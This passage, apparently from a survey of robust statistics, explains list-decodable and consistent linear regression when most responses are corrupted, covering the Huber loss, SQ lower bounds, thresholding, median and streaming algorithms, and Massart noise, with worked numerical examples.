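Both algorithms run in polynomial time for fixed α, but the exponents are enormous. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, compare them for Gaussian covariates, coefficients of length at most 1, a target error of 1/4 and small σ. They also give the performance of an exhaustive search, whose error is of order σ/α up to a logarithmic factor:

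| Method | Observations | Running time | List size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | O(d/α³) | Not efficient | O(1/α) |
| Karmalkar and colleagues | (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) | (d/α)^O(1/α⁸) | O(1/α) |
| Raghavendra and Yau | d^O(1/α⁴) | d^O(1/α⁸)·(1/α)^log(1/α) | (1/α)^O(log(1/α)) |

For α = 1/4, 1/α⁴ is 256 and 1/α⁸ is 65,536, so neither algorithm is practical. Even with exhaustive search, any method whose list size is polynomial in 1/α has an error of at least order σ/α in high dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor, so more data cannot make the best candidate converge to the truth.

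Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that no fast algorithm avoids an exponent that grows as α shrinks. When σ ≤ α, an SQ algorithm that gets within 1/4 of the truth must make exponentially many queries, return an exponentially long list, or use queries so precise that simulating them takes about σ·d^Ω(1/√α) observations. In their hard instances, the clean covariates at a given response are shifted along β* and unusually narrow in that direction. The outliers hide this by making the mixture match a standard Gaussian in many of its low-order moments, and the number of matched moments grows as α falls. An algorithm that uses averages must therefore estimate a higher moment, which takes many observations in high dimensions.

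A wide gap remains between the lower bound, with an exponent of order 1/√α, and the algorithms, with exponents of order 1/α⁴. The clean responses in these instances are noisy, so the caveat about SQ bounds for exact data applies less here.

The difficulty comes more from the adversary than from the shortage of points on the true line. When the data come from k equally common, well-separated regression lines and there is no adversary, a known algorithm learns all the lines with sample size and running time only quasi-polynomial in k. The SQ bound rules out matching this by treating the other k − 1 lines as arbitrary outliers.

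A list becomes useful once the learner has a little trusted data. In the example with 50 points on each of two lines, the list is {2, −3}, and a single verified observation at x = 1 with response 2 shows that the correct slope is 2.

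## Consistent regression when most responses are corrupted

If the errors are independent of the covariates, d'Orsi and colleagues can estimate β* by minimising a single convex function, without needing a list of candidates or trusted data.

Their main theorem assumes that the covariates are independent standard Gaussians. The adversary writes down the whole noise vector η = (η_1, …, η_n) before the sampling. At least αn of its entries must lie between −1 and 1, and the others can have any size. Random noise also qualifies if it is independent of the covariates. Let β̂ be the minimiser of the Huber loss, defined below. If n is at least a large constant times d/α², then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−d),

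‖β̂ − β*‖² ≤ C·d/(α²n),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and C is a constant. The error is thus at most of order 1/α times √(d/n), the error of least squares on clean data with σ = 1. The estimator is consistent whenever n grows faster than d/α². With ten covariates, for example, α can shrink like n^(−0.4), which leaves about 4,000 good responses in a million.

Errors of this kind occur in a camera with a few dead pixels, an example from *Consistent Robust Regression* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2017). The dead pixels cause systematic errors that are unrelated to the scene in the photograph.

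### The Huber loss

The Huber loss of a candidate β is f(β) = (1/n) Σ Φ(y_i − x_i·β), with the penalty

- Φ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ 2,
- Φ(t) = 2|t| − 2 if |t| > 2.

The two pieces meet at |t| = 2, where both have value 2 and slope ±2. The proof uses only the first two derivatives of Φ. The first derivative is t in the quadratic zone and ±2 outside it, so a response that is off by a million affects the minimizer as much as one that is off by three. The second derivative is 1 in the quadratic zone and 0 outside it. Since Φ is convex, f is too, so every local minimum of f is global.

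### Gradient and curvature

The proof compares the slope of the loss at β* with its curvature around β*. Let g be the length of the gradient at β*, and suppose the loss has curvature at least κ in every direction around β*. At distance r from β*, the loss then exceeds its value at β* by at least −gr + κr²/2. This is positive once r exceeds 2g/κ, so the minimiser lies within 2g/κ of β*. The curvature bound only has to hold slightly beyond that distance, because a convex function that rises above its starting value along a ray stays above it.

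**The gradient is small.** At β* the residuals are the η_i, so the gradient is, up to its sign,

(1/n) Σ Φ′(η_i)·x_i.

Each Φ′(η_i) is a number between −2 and 2 that the adversary fixed before the sampling, and the x_i are independent Gaussian vectors, so the sum is also Gaussian. Each of its d coordinates has a standard deviation of at most 2/√n, so g is at most about 2√(d/n), however large the outliers are.

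**The curvature is at least of order α.** Outliers with residuals beyond 2 neither add nor subtract curvature. The αn inliers have |η_i| ≤ 1, so each stays in the quadratic zone as long as moving from β* to β* + u changes its fitted value by at most 1, that is, |x_i·u| ≤ 1. It then contributes (x_i·u)² to the curvature, which averages ‖u‖² over Gaussian covariates. Since a fraction α of the observations contributes this much, κ is at least of order α.

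The ratio 2g/κ is then about 4√(d/n)/α, whose square is of order d/(α²n), as the theorem states.

The difficult step is showing that the curvature persists far enough from β*. A Gaussian vector x_i has length about √d, so allowing only moves with ‖u‖ ≤ 1/√d is an easy way to keep every inlier in the quadratic zone. *Convergence of the Huber Regression M-Estimate in the Presence of Dense Outliers* (Tsakonas, Jaldén and colleagues, 2014) uses this restriction in its proof. But the error bound √(d/(α²n)) must then be smaller than 1/√d, which requires n to be of order d²/α².

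d'Orsi and colleagues let a few inliers leave the quadratic zone. They show that for every move with ‖u‖ ≤ 1/6, whatever its direction, at most one inlier in 200 has |x_i·u| > 1. The values (x_i·u)² of all inliers add up to at least 0.81·αn‖u‖², and the largest 1/200 of them add up to at most 0.18·αn‖u‖². Dropping those leaves a curvature of at least 0.63α out to a constant distance, and n only has to be of order d/α². With 1,000 covariates this reduces the required sample by a factor of about 1,000.

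A computer does not have to find the exact minimum. The same argument covers every β whose loss is only slightly above the minimum.

### An example with 90% of the responses wrong

For d = 20, α = 0.1 and n = 200,000, the ratio d/(α²n) is 0.01, so the theorem's rate gives an error of order 0.1. The published proof does not cover this case because its constants are loose and require at least four million observations, but the error is easy to compute for a specific corruption.

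Suppose 20,000 responses are exactly right and the other 180,000 are too high by 1,000. Near β* every outlier has derivative 2 and every inlier is in the quadratic zone, so the error u of the Huber estimate solves

Σ_inliers (x_i·u)·x_i = 2 Σ_outliers x_i.

The left side is about 20,000·u. Each coordinate of the right side has a standard deviation of 2√180,000, or about 850, so the right side has length about 850·√20 ≈ 3,800. The Huber estimate is therefore off by about 3,800/20,000 = 0.19, or roughly 0.04 per coefficient. Least squares on the same data is off by about 9.5. If the errors are a million instead of 1,000, least squares is off by about 9,500 and the Huber estimate is still off by 0.19. With four times as many observations and the same proportions, the Huber estimate's error halves.

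The error of 0.19 is also proportional to the threshold where the penalty changes from quadratic to linear, which is 2 here. With a threshold of 0.02, the error is 0.0019. As the threshold approaches zero, the Huber loss approaches the sum of absolute residuals, whose minimiser is exactly β* in this example.

This helps only because the good responses are exact. If the penalty changes at h, the gradient is at most of order h√(d/n), while the curvature is at least about the share of responses whose noise is below h/2. When the good responses carry ordinary noise, making h much smaller than that noise reduces the share as fast as it reduces h, so the error bound does not improve. A good choice of h therefore depends on the scale σ of the ordinary noise. If σ is known, one can divide the responses by it and apply the theorem. d'Orsi and colleagues note that nobody knows whether σ can in general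 be estimated from X and y alone.

### Errors that follow the covariates

Now suppose that, in the same example, the adversary sees the covariates. It picks a unit vector v, then adds 1,000 to each response it corrupts if x_i·v is positive and subtracts 1,000 if it is negative. All 180,000 outliers contribute to the gradient with the same sign along v. The gradient in that direction is 2 · 0.9 · 0.80 = 1.44, where 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. With independent errors, the whole gradient had length 0.019.

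The inliers cannot balance this, because they contribute at most 2 · 0.1 · 0.80 = 0.16 in the opposite direction, however far the estimate moves. The loss therefore keeps falling along v until many outlier residuals change sign, so the minimum is about 785 from β*. More observations do not change this distance, and errors of a million would raise it to about 785,000.

In both versions, the inliers supply curvature proportional to αn before averaging, but the gradient, a sum of n bounded terms Φ′(η_i)·x_i, grows at different rates. If the signs of the errors are unrelated to the covariates, the terms mostly cancel and the sum grows like √n, so even a small α is enough once n is large. If the signs match the covariates, the sum grows like n, and the ratio of gradient to curvature does not shrink. This accounts for most of the differences between oblivious and adaptive corruption in regression.

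Aligned corruption of fewer responses causes a smaller error, but more data still does not remove it. Suppose the adversary corrupts a random tenth of the responses in this way and the rest have Gaussian noise with σ = 1. The gradient along v is 0.16 and the curvature is about 0.86, so the Huber estimate is off by about 0.19 for every large n. In the example above, an error of that size required corrupting 90% of the responses, and more data would have removed it. Dalalyan and Thompson prove a matching guarantee for adversarial outliers in the responses. With a penalty that favours sparse coefficients, the Huber estimate has an error of order √(s/n) + ε, up to a logarithmic factor, where s is the number of nonzero coefficients. The √(s/n) term comes from sampling noise and the ε term from the aligned gradient.

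The permanent error comes from the Huber loss and is not inherent to the problem. When the corrupted positions are random, as they are here, a different estimator mentioned earlier is consistent for small ε.

### Designs that are not Gaussian

The proof of the main theorem relies on the randomness of the covariates. d'Orsi and colleagues also prove a version for an arbitrary fixed design matrix X, where only the noise is random. The entries of η must be independent and symmetric about zero, and each must have probability at least α of lying between −1 and 1. The signs of the Φ′(η_i) are then random, so the terms of the gradient cancel as before. The average squared gap between fitted and true values, (1/n)‖X(β̂ − β*)‖², is again at most of order d/(α²n).

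The noise distributions can differ from one observation to the next, and the bound holds for every choice of them. An adversary can therefore look at X and put the largest errors on the observations it considers most informative. The rate doesn't get worse as long as the sign of each error is a fair coin flip that doesn't depend on X, and each response still has probability α of being nearly correct.

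This version also requires the design to be well-spread, a term from d'Orsi and colleagues. For some large constant C, any set of at most C·d/α² observations must account for at most 81% of the squared length of any vector of fitted values Xβ. This means no change in the coefficients can have nearly all of its effect on a few observations. Gaussian designs are well-spread with high probability when n is large enough.

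The number d/α² comes from the curvature argument. The columns of X are scaled so that the average of (x_i·u)² over the observations is ‖u‖². The curvature must persist up to a distance r of order √(d/(α²n)). At that distance the squares (x_i·u)² sum to r²n, which is of order d/α², so at most r²n of them can exceed 1. Under the spread condition, the remaining observations account for at least 19% of the total. Each of them is an inlier with probability at least α and then lies in the quadratic zone, so the curvature is still of order α. Without the spread condition, a change of coefficients could affect only a few observations. All of them could then leave the quadratic zone at once, and the curvature in that direction would vanish.

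Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that only five flats in a dataset of 200,000 have a roof terrace, and that each response is wrong with probability 0.9. All five rents are then wrong with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If those errors are huge, no estimator can recover how much a terrace adds to the rent. d'Orsi and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever some change of coefficients affects far fewer than 1/α observations.

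Recovery is impossible at 1/α, while the theorem of d'Orsi and colleagues starts to apply at d/α². With d = 20 and α = 0.1, these thresholds are 10 and 2,000, up to constants. d'Orsi and colleagues think their condition is probably stronger than necessary.

### The intercept and the need for symmetric noise

Most regressions include an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. It is the coefficient of a covariate that equals 1 in every observation. An adversary knows this value without seeing the data, so being oblivious does not restrict what it can do to the intercept.

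Suppose again that 90% of the responses are too high by 1,000, but the model now has an intercept whose true value is 0. The gradient in the direction of the intercept is 2 · 0.9 = 1.8, and the Huber estimate of the intercept is near 1,000. No estimator can distinguish this case from one in which the intercept is 1,000 and 10% of the responses are too low by 1,000.

More data cannot remove the effect of even a slight asymmetry in the noise. An intercept of 1 with noise centred at 0 produces the same data as an intercept of 0.999 with noise centred at 0.001, so the intercept can be determined only by assuming where the noise is centred.

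The main theorem needs no such assumption because Gaussian covariates are symmetric. Multiplying an observation's covariates and response by the same random sign s_i preserves the linear relation and turns the noise η_i into s_iη_i, which is symmetric. The new covariates s_i·x_i are still Gaussian and are independent of s_i. This argument fails with an intercept because the column of ones becomes a column with entries s_i, and the noise s_iη_i depends on it.

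Covariates that are always positive cause a similar problem in a model without an intercept. Floor areas are never negative, so if most recorded rents are too high, the estimated rent per square metre is too high as well.

For fixed designs, d'Orsi and colleagues also show that the noise can be asymmetric if its median is zero and the penalty switches from quadratic to linear at 1/n, very close to zero. This result needs a few further conditions on the noise, and the error bound grows by a factor of order log n. Suppose the noise is 0 in 10% of the observations, +1,000 in 45% and −0.5 in 45%. The median of the noise is 0, so in a model with only an intercept, the median of the responses equals the true intercept. But if the penalty switches at 2, the outliers at +1,000 have derivative 2 at the true intercept and those at −0.5 have derivative −0.5, so the estimate is about 1.2 too high. When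 the switch is close to zero, the two kinds of outlier have derivatives of equal size and opposite sign, which cancel because the two groups are equally large.

The errors of different observations must also be independent. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the errors are all positive or all negative. Each error has a symmetric distribution, but in any one dataset they all shift the apparent intercept in the same direction. d'Orsi and colleagues construct a case where the intercept is either 0 or 1 and the resulting datasets are identical half the time.

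The slopes are less vulnerable than the intercept. One way to estimate them is to pair the observations at random and subtract one member of each pair from the other. This cancels the intercept, and the difference of the two errors is symmetric because the order within the pair is random. However, a difference is only certain to be an inlier if both responses are, so the inlier fraction can fall from α to about α², which raises the required sample size from order d/α² to order d/α⁴.

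*Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm that does not require symmetric noise or mean-zero covariates. It covers responses of the form g(w*·x) plus noise, where g is a known increasing function with bounded slope and w* is the coefficient vector. Recovery is impossible if some w far from w* makes g(w·x) nearly equal to g(w*·x) plus a constant for most x, because the adversary can then choose noise that makes w and w* indistinguishable. In linear regression, where g(t) = t, this happens only if some combination of the covariates is nearly constant, for example when one covariate is always 1.

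### No estimator has a better rate

The bound d/(α²n) is optimal up to a constant factor. Gaussian noise with a large standard deviation σ lies between −1 and 1 with probability about 0.8/σ, so it satisfies the assumptions of both theorems with α ≈ 0.8/σ. The best possible squared error under this noise is of order σ²d/n, or equivalently d/(α²n). If n is at most d/α², the error of every estimator stays above a constant.

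With σ = 8, α is about 0.1. For d = 20 and n = 200,000, no estimator can have a typical error much below 8√(20/200,000) = 0.08. Least squares attains this error, and the Huber estimate has an error of about 0.095. The Huber loss therefore loses little accuracy when the noise is large but has no outliers, and it also works when the noise contains outliers that would ruin least squares.

The bound also applies to noise without a mean or variance. For example, a standard Cauchy variable lies between −1 and 1 half the time, so α = 0.5 and the bound on the squared error is only about four times as large as with α = 1.

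In this worst case, a learner cannot identify a separate group of good responses, because the noise values within ±1 are just the central part of a wide bell curve. If the learner knew which 20,000 of the 200,000 responses were good, and these had noise with standard deviation 1, least squares on them alone would have an error of about √(20/20,000) ≈ 0.03. Not knowing which responses are good raises the squared error from d/(αn) to d/(α²n).

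When the good responses are exactly right, d/α observations can determine β*, so the larger sample is not always necessary. Diakonikolas and colleagues built their hard cases for fast algorithms in that setting by rounding the errors in the Gaussian example to a grid whose spacing is proportional to α, so that a share of order α of the errors is exactly zero. An exhaustive search can exploit the exact zeros, but an SQ algorithm cannot do so efficiently, because statistical queries barely distinguish the rounded errors from the continuous ones.

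### Earlier results

Pollard (1991), in *Asymptotics for Least Absolute Deviation Regression Estimators*, proved that the coefficients minimising the sum of absolute residuals are asymptotically normal for fixed designs. The analysis keeps the dimension and the noise distribution fixed while n grows, so it does not show how large n must be for a given d and α.

Tsakonas and colleagues were the first of this group to allow a share of outliers arbitrarily close to one. They showed that the Huber estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n for Gaussian designs, but their proof requires a sample of order d²/α².

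Three years later, Bhatia and colleagues presented what they called the first efficient and consistent estimator for a constant fraction of corrupted responses. Their comparison of earlier methods omits the 2014 Huber result. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the coefficients and estimating the corruptions, and needs only a nearly linear number of observations. Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* that the algorithm tolerates fewer than one corrupted response in a hundred.

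Suggala and colleagues' own algorithm, a randomised variant, is nearly as fast as least squares and tolerates a corrupted share that approaches one very slowly as n grows. The inlier fraction α must be at least of order 1/log log n, or 1/log n with a worse error rate. For a million observations, ignoring constants, these are 38% and 7%. D'Orsi and colleagues' theorem replaced the logarithms with a power of n. With ten covariates and a million observations, it applies once α is well above √(d/n), which is about 0.3%, ignoring constants.

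## Algorithms for oblivious outliers and the data they need

Standard solvers can minimise the Huber loss in polynomial time, but their running time grows faster than the size of the dataset. d'Orsi and colleagues note that, with large, high-dimensional data, a method may be usable only if it runs in O(nd) time, which is proportional to the number of entries in the design matrix. Several simpler procedures run in O(nd) time or close to it, but they assume more about the covariates or need a larger inlier fraction.

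### Dropping the largest residuals

Iterative hard thresholding fits the coefficients by least squares, keeps the k observations with the smallest absolute residuals, refits on those alone, and repeats until the kept set stops changing. Bhatia, Jain and Kar proposed it for regression with corrupted responses in 2015. No round can increase the sum of the k squared residuals, because the refit minimises it for the current set and the selection minimises it for the current fit. The procedure therefore always stops, but it can stop at the wrong fit.

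Here are ten observations of one covariate with a true slope of 2. Six responses are too high by 30, and the other four carry small noise:

| x | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 0.1 | 30 | 30 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 30 | 0.3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| y | 3.1 | 28.4 | 31.2 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 27.6 | 0.7 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 33.2 |
| y/x | 2.07 | −35.5 | 52 | 2.1 | 1.9 | −23 | 3.5 | 14 | −58 | 20.75 |

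Least squares on all ten observations gives a slope of 5.5. With k = 4, the smallest residuals at that slope belong to the four good observations, and refitting on them gives 2.07. But if the procedure starts from a slope of 20, the four smallest residuals belong to x = 0.2, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.5, and the last two are corrupted. Refitting gives 14.5, and the procedure stops because the same four observations again have the smallest residuals.

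Thresholding handles enormous errors easily. In the earlier example with 200,000 observations, 180,000 responses were too high by 1,000 and least squares was off by 9.5. At the least-squares fit, the residuals of the good responses rarely exceed 40, and those of the bad responses are close to 1,000. One round of thresholding separates them perfectly, and refitting on the good responses gives β* exactly because those responses contain no error, whereas the Huber estimate was still off by 0.19.

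Moderate errors in the fit are harder to remove. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with σ = 8, so that a tenth of it lies within ±1, and the procedure keeps the tenth of the observations with the smallest residuals. The noise density is almost flat over this window, so the kept residuals spread evenly across it whether the fit is right or wrong. Each refit then removes only about 0.5% of the remaining error. With 20 covariates and 200,000 observations, a fit that is off by 1 improves by 0.005 per round, less than the sampling error of about 0.02 in each refit, so the procedure can stop at almost any fit with an error near 1. If it instead keeps the 68% of observations with residuals within ±8, each round removes 29% of the error.

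The right threshold thus depends on the noise, which the learner doesn't know. Suggala and colleagues choose it adaptively as the algorithm runs and use randomness to escape bad stopping points like the slope of 14.5 above. Their estimator remains consistent under Cauchy noise. However, d'Orsi and colleagues observe that the sample size this method needs grows exponentially in 1/α, so the inlier fraction may shrink only logarithmically as n grows.

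### Medians, one coordinate at a time

d'Orsi and colleagues avoid the choice of a threshold by taking medians. For one covariate, the algorithm computes the ratios y_i/x_i for observations with |x_i| ≥ 1/2 and returns their median. Discarding small covariates matters because division by them magnifies ordinary noise: in the table, noise of 0.3 turns into a ratio of 3.5 at x = 0.2. The other nine ratios, in order, are

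−58, −35.5, −23, 1.9, 2.07, 2.1, 14, 20.75, 52,

and the median is 2.07. Six of the nine responses are wrong, but three of the wrong ratios fall on each side.

With d covariates, the algorithm does this separately for each coordinate j, using the ratios y_i/X_ij. The other covariates now act as extra noise. If β* = (2, 100), the first coordinate's ratio is 2 + 100·X_i2/X_i1 + η_i/X_i1. Even when η_i = 0, this ratio is typically about 100 away from 2. The middle term is symmetric and independent of the sign of X_i1, so the median still aims at 2, but its error is about 100 times as large as before. For all d coordinates together, one step has an error of order

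(1 + ‖β*‖)·√(d·log d/n)/α.

The remedy is to subtract the fitted values from the responses and take medians again. The subtraction leaves a new regression problem whose true coefficients are the error of the first estimate. If there are enough observations for each round to halve the error, ten rounds are enough to estimate a coefficient vector of length 1,000 with an error of about 1. The last round uses half of the data and reduces the squared error to order d·log d/(α²n), which is a factor of log d above the best possible rate.

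Each round must use observations that no earlier round has used. Otherwise the remaining coefficients would depend on the same covariates and errors that enter the next medians, and the errors would no longer be oblivious to the covariates. The algorithm therefore splits the data into about log Δ groups, where Δ is an upper bound on 10 + ‖β*‖ that the user must supply. The number of observations required is

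n ≥ C·(d/α²)·ln Δ·(ln d + ln ln Δ).

With d = 20, α = 0.1 and Δ = 1,000, this is C times 68,000, compared with a constant times 2,000 for the Huber loss. The total running time is O(nd).

A user who has no bound on ‖β*‖ can run least squares on half of the data to get a rough fit, then use the median algorithm on the other half to estimate only the error of that fit. In the earlier example where the bad responses were wrong by a million, the least-squares error was about 9,500, and ln 9,500 is only 9.2. This method works if the errors in the responses are no larger than some fixed power of n.

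The method also needs independent covariates. Suppose three Gaussian covariates have pairwise correlation 0.9 and remaining coefficients all equal to 1. The median ratio for the first covariate is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 instead of 1, because the other two covariates move with it. Subtracting 2.8 leaves −1.8, so the coefficients grow in magnitude by a factor of 1.8 every round. d'Orsi and colleagues handle correlated Gaussian covariates by first estimating their covariance matrix, which raises the running time to order nd², up to logarithmic factors.

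### One observation at a time

Stochastic gradient descent on the absolute loss |y − x·β| reads each observation once and needs neither groups of data nor a stored design matrix. If the response y is above the prediction x·β, it adds γx to the estimate β, where γ is a small step size. If y is below the prediction, it subtracts γx. The size of the residual does not affect the update. Pesme and Flammarion studied this method for oblivious outliers in 2020.

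For standard Gaussian covariates, outliers don't push stochastic gradient descent on the absolute loss away from β* on average. When the current estimate is at distance r from β*, an observation with noise η moves it towards β* by an average of 2γ·φ(η/r), where γ is the step size and φ is the standard Gaussian density. This average is 0.80γ for an exact response and practically zero for an error of 1,000 at r = 1, and it is never negative. Outliers therefore add random steps of length about γ√d, and averaging the successive estimates cancels most of them. If the good responses carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the standard theory of averaged stochastic gradient descent gives a typical error of at most about 1.25σ√(d/n)/α for long streams. The error with the Huber loss depends on d, n and α in the same way.

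| Method | Covariates | Inlier fraction α | Observations, up to constants | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding of Bhatia and colleagues | Gaussian | Above about 0.99 | d, up to logarithms | A series of repeated fits |
| Thresholding of Suggala and colleagues | Gaussian | At least order 1/log log n | Nearly linear in d, exponential in 1/α | Nearly linear |
| Repeated medians | Gaussian | Above √(d/n), up to logarithms | d/α², times logarithms | O(nd) |
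| Gradient descent on the absolute loss | Gaussian | Any fixed value, for long streams | d/α² | O(nd), in one pass |
| Huber loss | Gaussian or well-spread | Above √(d/n) | d/α² | Polynomial |
| Exhaustive search, exact inliers only | Gaussian | Above d/n | d/α, up to logarithms | Exponential in d |

### The price of speed

The last row of the table shows the gap between the number of observations needed to identify β* and the number that fast algorithms need. When the good responses are exact, β* fits about αn observations perfectly. Any other coefficient vector fits at most d, because d observations already determine it and another Gaussian observation fits it with probability zero. Slightly more than d/α observations are therefore enough to identify β*.

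Finding β* this way can take an impractical amount of computation. One could solve for β from d randomly chosen observations and check how many others fit, but this succeeds only if all d are clean. With d = 20 and α = 0.1, the probability of that is 10⁻²⁰. The 2025 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues describes a search that tries every candidate on a fine grid and picks the one with the most residuals near zero. To reach an accuracy of 0.1 in the same example, the grid needs at least 10⁸⁰ points.

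This search is an SQ algorithm, since it uses only estimated shares of observations with small residuals. Statistical queries can also minimise a slightly modified Huber loss in polynomial time, with a precision that corresponds to about d/α² observations, so the SQ class contains methods at both ends of the gap. The paper's lower bound of about √d/α² rules out any fast method in the class that matches the search's 1/α dependence.

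The proof uses the grid-valued errors described earlier, which follow a discrete Gaussian distribution. Each error is a multiple of a spacing s, with probability proportional to the Gaussian density at that point. For α = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a spacing of 0.25 gives 0 a probability of 10%, ±0.25 about 9.7% each, and ±0.5 about 8.8% each. The distribution's variance matches that of the continuous Gaussian to more than 100 decimal places.

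The hard problem is to decide whether the responses depend on the covariates at all. In one case y is independent of x. In the other, y = ρ·(v·x) + η, where v is a hidden random direction, ρ is a small signal strength and η is discrete Gaussian noise. Given y, two things are unusual about the covariates along v:

- Their mean is ρy instead of 0. Continuous Gaussian noise would cause the same shift, and detecting it takes about √d/ρ² observations.
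- They lie on a grid of spacing s/ρ, because y − ρ·(v·x) must be a multiple of s. This would reveal v exactly.

If s/ρ is small, the grid has little effect on averages. For a random v in high dimension, a fixed query is so unlikely to detect the grid that an SQ algorithm would need more than polynomially many queries. This leaves only the shift in the mean for the algorithm to use. Setting ρ to α times a logarithmic factor makes the grid fine enough and gives the bound √d/α².

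A lower bound for this test implies one for estimation, because an estimator accurate to within ρ/4 can be used to perform the test. One can run the estimator on half of the data, apply one random rotation to all the covariates in the other half, run the estimator on that half, and rotate the second answer back. If the responses depend on x, the two answers point in similar directions. If they don't, the random rotation makes the second answer point in a random direction, even if the estimator always returns the same vector.

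Testing is easier than estimating, so the bound is a factor of √d below the d/α² that Diakonikolas and colleagues conjectured. Efficient algorithms can solve this test with about √d/α² observations, so proving the conjecture would require a different hard instance. Diakonikolas and colleagues also expect their current instance to be hard for low-degree polynomials but don't prove it.

The bound does not cover algorithms that use exact relations, such as the one in this instance, where every observation satisfies y_i = x_i·β* + s·k_i for some small integer k_i. Any d + 1 covariate vectors are linearly dependent, so some combination of the observations eliminates β* and leaves an equation in which only the k_i are unknown. Lattice reduction, a technique for finding small integer solutions, can solve such equations when the data are recorded to enough digits, and β* then follows from d + 1 observations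 regardless of α. This instance is therefore hard for methods based on averages, but not for every fast method. Lattice reduction would not solve the general problem, because an adversary can choose errors that don't lie on a grid.

### Responses that are not linear

The 2023 algorithm mentioned earlier, for generalized linear models with clean responses g(w*·x), also covers cases where the data do not determine w*. If only one answer is possible, it returns a close estimate. Otherwise it returns a short list with at least one candidate close to w*.

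A bend in g can make it possible to recover an intercept that linear regression could not. Suppose g(t) = max(t, 0), as for a meter that cannot register negative values, and the clean response is g(b + x) for a standard Gaussian covariate x and an unknown intercept b. If 90% of the responses are too high by 1,000, a linear model with intercept b + 1,000 fits the data as well as the true one. With the meter and b = 0, no such alternative exists, because the clean response is flat for x < 0 and rises for x > 0, while an intercept of 1,000 would move the bend to x = −1,000, far outside the data.

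With b = 5, the bend lies at x = −5, and a standard Gaussian falls below that point about three times in ten million draws. The response therefore looks linear in an ordinary dataset, and both b and b + 1,000 belong on the list. Knowing the percentile of zero in the noise distribution is enough to choose between them. In this example, zero lies in the lowest tenth of the noise under the true intercept and in the upper nine tenths under the false one. One way to fix the percentile is to assume that the noise has median zero, as d'Orsi and colleagues do for fixed designs.

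### A fast solver under oblivious and worse noise

The Kaczmarz method solves large systems of linear equations one equation at a time. With covariates of length 1, it replaces the estimate β by β + (y − x·β)·x, the nearest point that satisfies the new equation. A single huge error therefore moves the estimate far from the truth. In *Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise*, Battaglia, Cai and colleagues (2026) analyse a version that guards against such errors. They assume that observations arrive in a stream, uncorrupted responses are exact, and covariates are uniform on the unit sphere. Each step draws D + 1 new observations, computes a quantile of the absolute residuals of the first D, and uses the last observation only if its absolute residual does not exceed that quantile.

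In both noise models, each response is corrupted independently with probability ε. Under oblivious noise, the errors are independent of everything else. Under Massart noise, the adversary chooses each error after seeing the covariates, the true coefficients and the current estimate. With high probability, the estimation error shrinks by a constant factor about every d steps, for ε up to about 32% under oblivious noise and about 7% under Massart noise.

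The Massart limit comes from balancing the progress made on clean observations against the damage done by corrupted ones. The adversary does the most damage with an error that puts the residual exactly at the quantile with the wrong sign, so that the algorithm accepts the observation and takes the longest allowed step away from β*. With q = 0.85 and ε = 0.069, this raises the squared error by up to 5.7‖β − β*‖²/d, while a clean observation lowers it by 0.42‖β − β*‖²/d on average. Clean observations are 13.5 times as common, so gains and losses cancel. An oblivious error of fixed size matters only while the current residuals are of comparable size, because the algorithm rejects it when it is much larger than them and it does little harm when it is much smaller.

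D must grow like log T, where T is the number of steps, because a quantile that is far too high at any step can admit a disastrous observation. For ε = 1%, q = 0.75 and T = 20,000, Battaglia and colleagues guarantee convergence with D = 13 (280,000 observations) under oblivious noise and D = 25 (520,000 observations) under Massart noise. They consider 25 conservative.

Neither limit proves that recovery is impossible above it. Repeated medians, for example, tolerate oblivious errors in far more than 32% of the responses, though they converge more slowly. Under Massart noise, the two-line construction rules out every method at ε = 50%, but this analysis gives no guarantee for ε between 7% and 50%.

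## Adaptive corruption of responses with clean covariates

A Massart adversary sees the covariates before choosing each error, yet the Kaczmarz method still converges to β* because the clean responses in that analysis are exact. Ordinary noise makes the problem harder, since the adversary can hide small errors in it. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) found the best possible error for this case. The covariates are clean standard Gaussians, and with the same probability ε at every x, the response comes from the adversary's distribution Q_x. If ε is below some small constant, the optimal error is of order

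σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε² /d + e)),

where e ≈ 2.718 keeps the logarithm at 1 or more. Under Huber contamination the second term would be σε, which more data cannot reduce. Here it tends to zero as n/d grows, so a consistent estimator exists even when a constant share of the responses is corrupt.

### Why large covariates help

Suppose there is one covariate, ε = 0.1, and two candidate slopes differ by δ. As in the argument for the error floor, the adversary can hide the difference at x only if the two clean response distributions are within total variation distance 1/9, which requires δ|x| ≤ 0.28σ. It can therefore hide a slope difference of up to 0.28σ at |x| = 1 but only 0.09σ at |x| = 3. The Huber construction avoids this limit by adding false covariates, which this adversary cannot do.

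The one-dimensional estimator of Diakonikolas and colleagues discards every observation with |x_i| below a threshold t and runs median regression on the rest. A higher threshold reduces the harm from each corrupt response but leaves fewer observations. With n(t) observations left, the error is of order (σ/t)(1/√n(t) + ε).

The calculation below shows the trade-off for a million observations and ε = 0.1. The systematic error is the shift in the estimated slope when every corrupt response raises it as much as possible.

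| Observations kept | Number | Systematic error | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.112σ | 0.001σ |
| \|x\| ≥ 2 | 45,500 | 0.058σ | 0.003σ |
| \|x\| ≥ 3 | 2,700 | 0.042σ | 0.008σ |
| \|x\| ≥ 4 | 63 | 0.033σ | 0.041σ |

Keeping only 0.27% of the data cuts the error by more than half. The threshold in the theorem, √(½ log(nε² + e)), is 2.1 here. A threshold near 3 does better, because the theorem only gives orders of magnitude.

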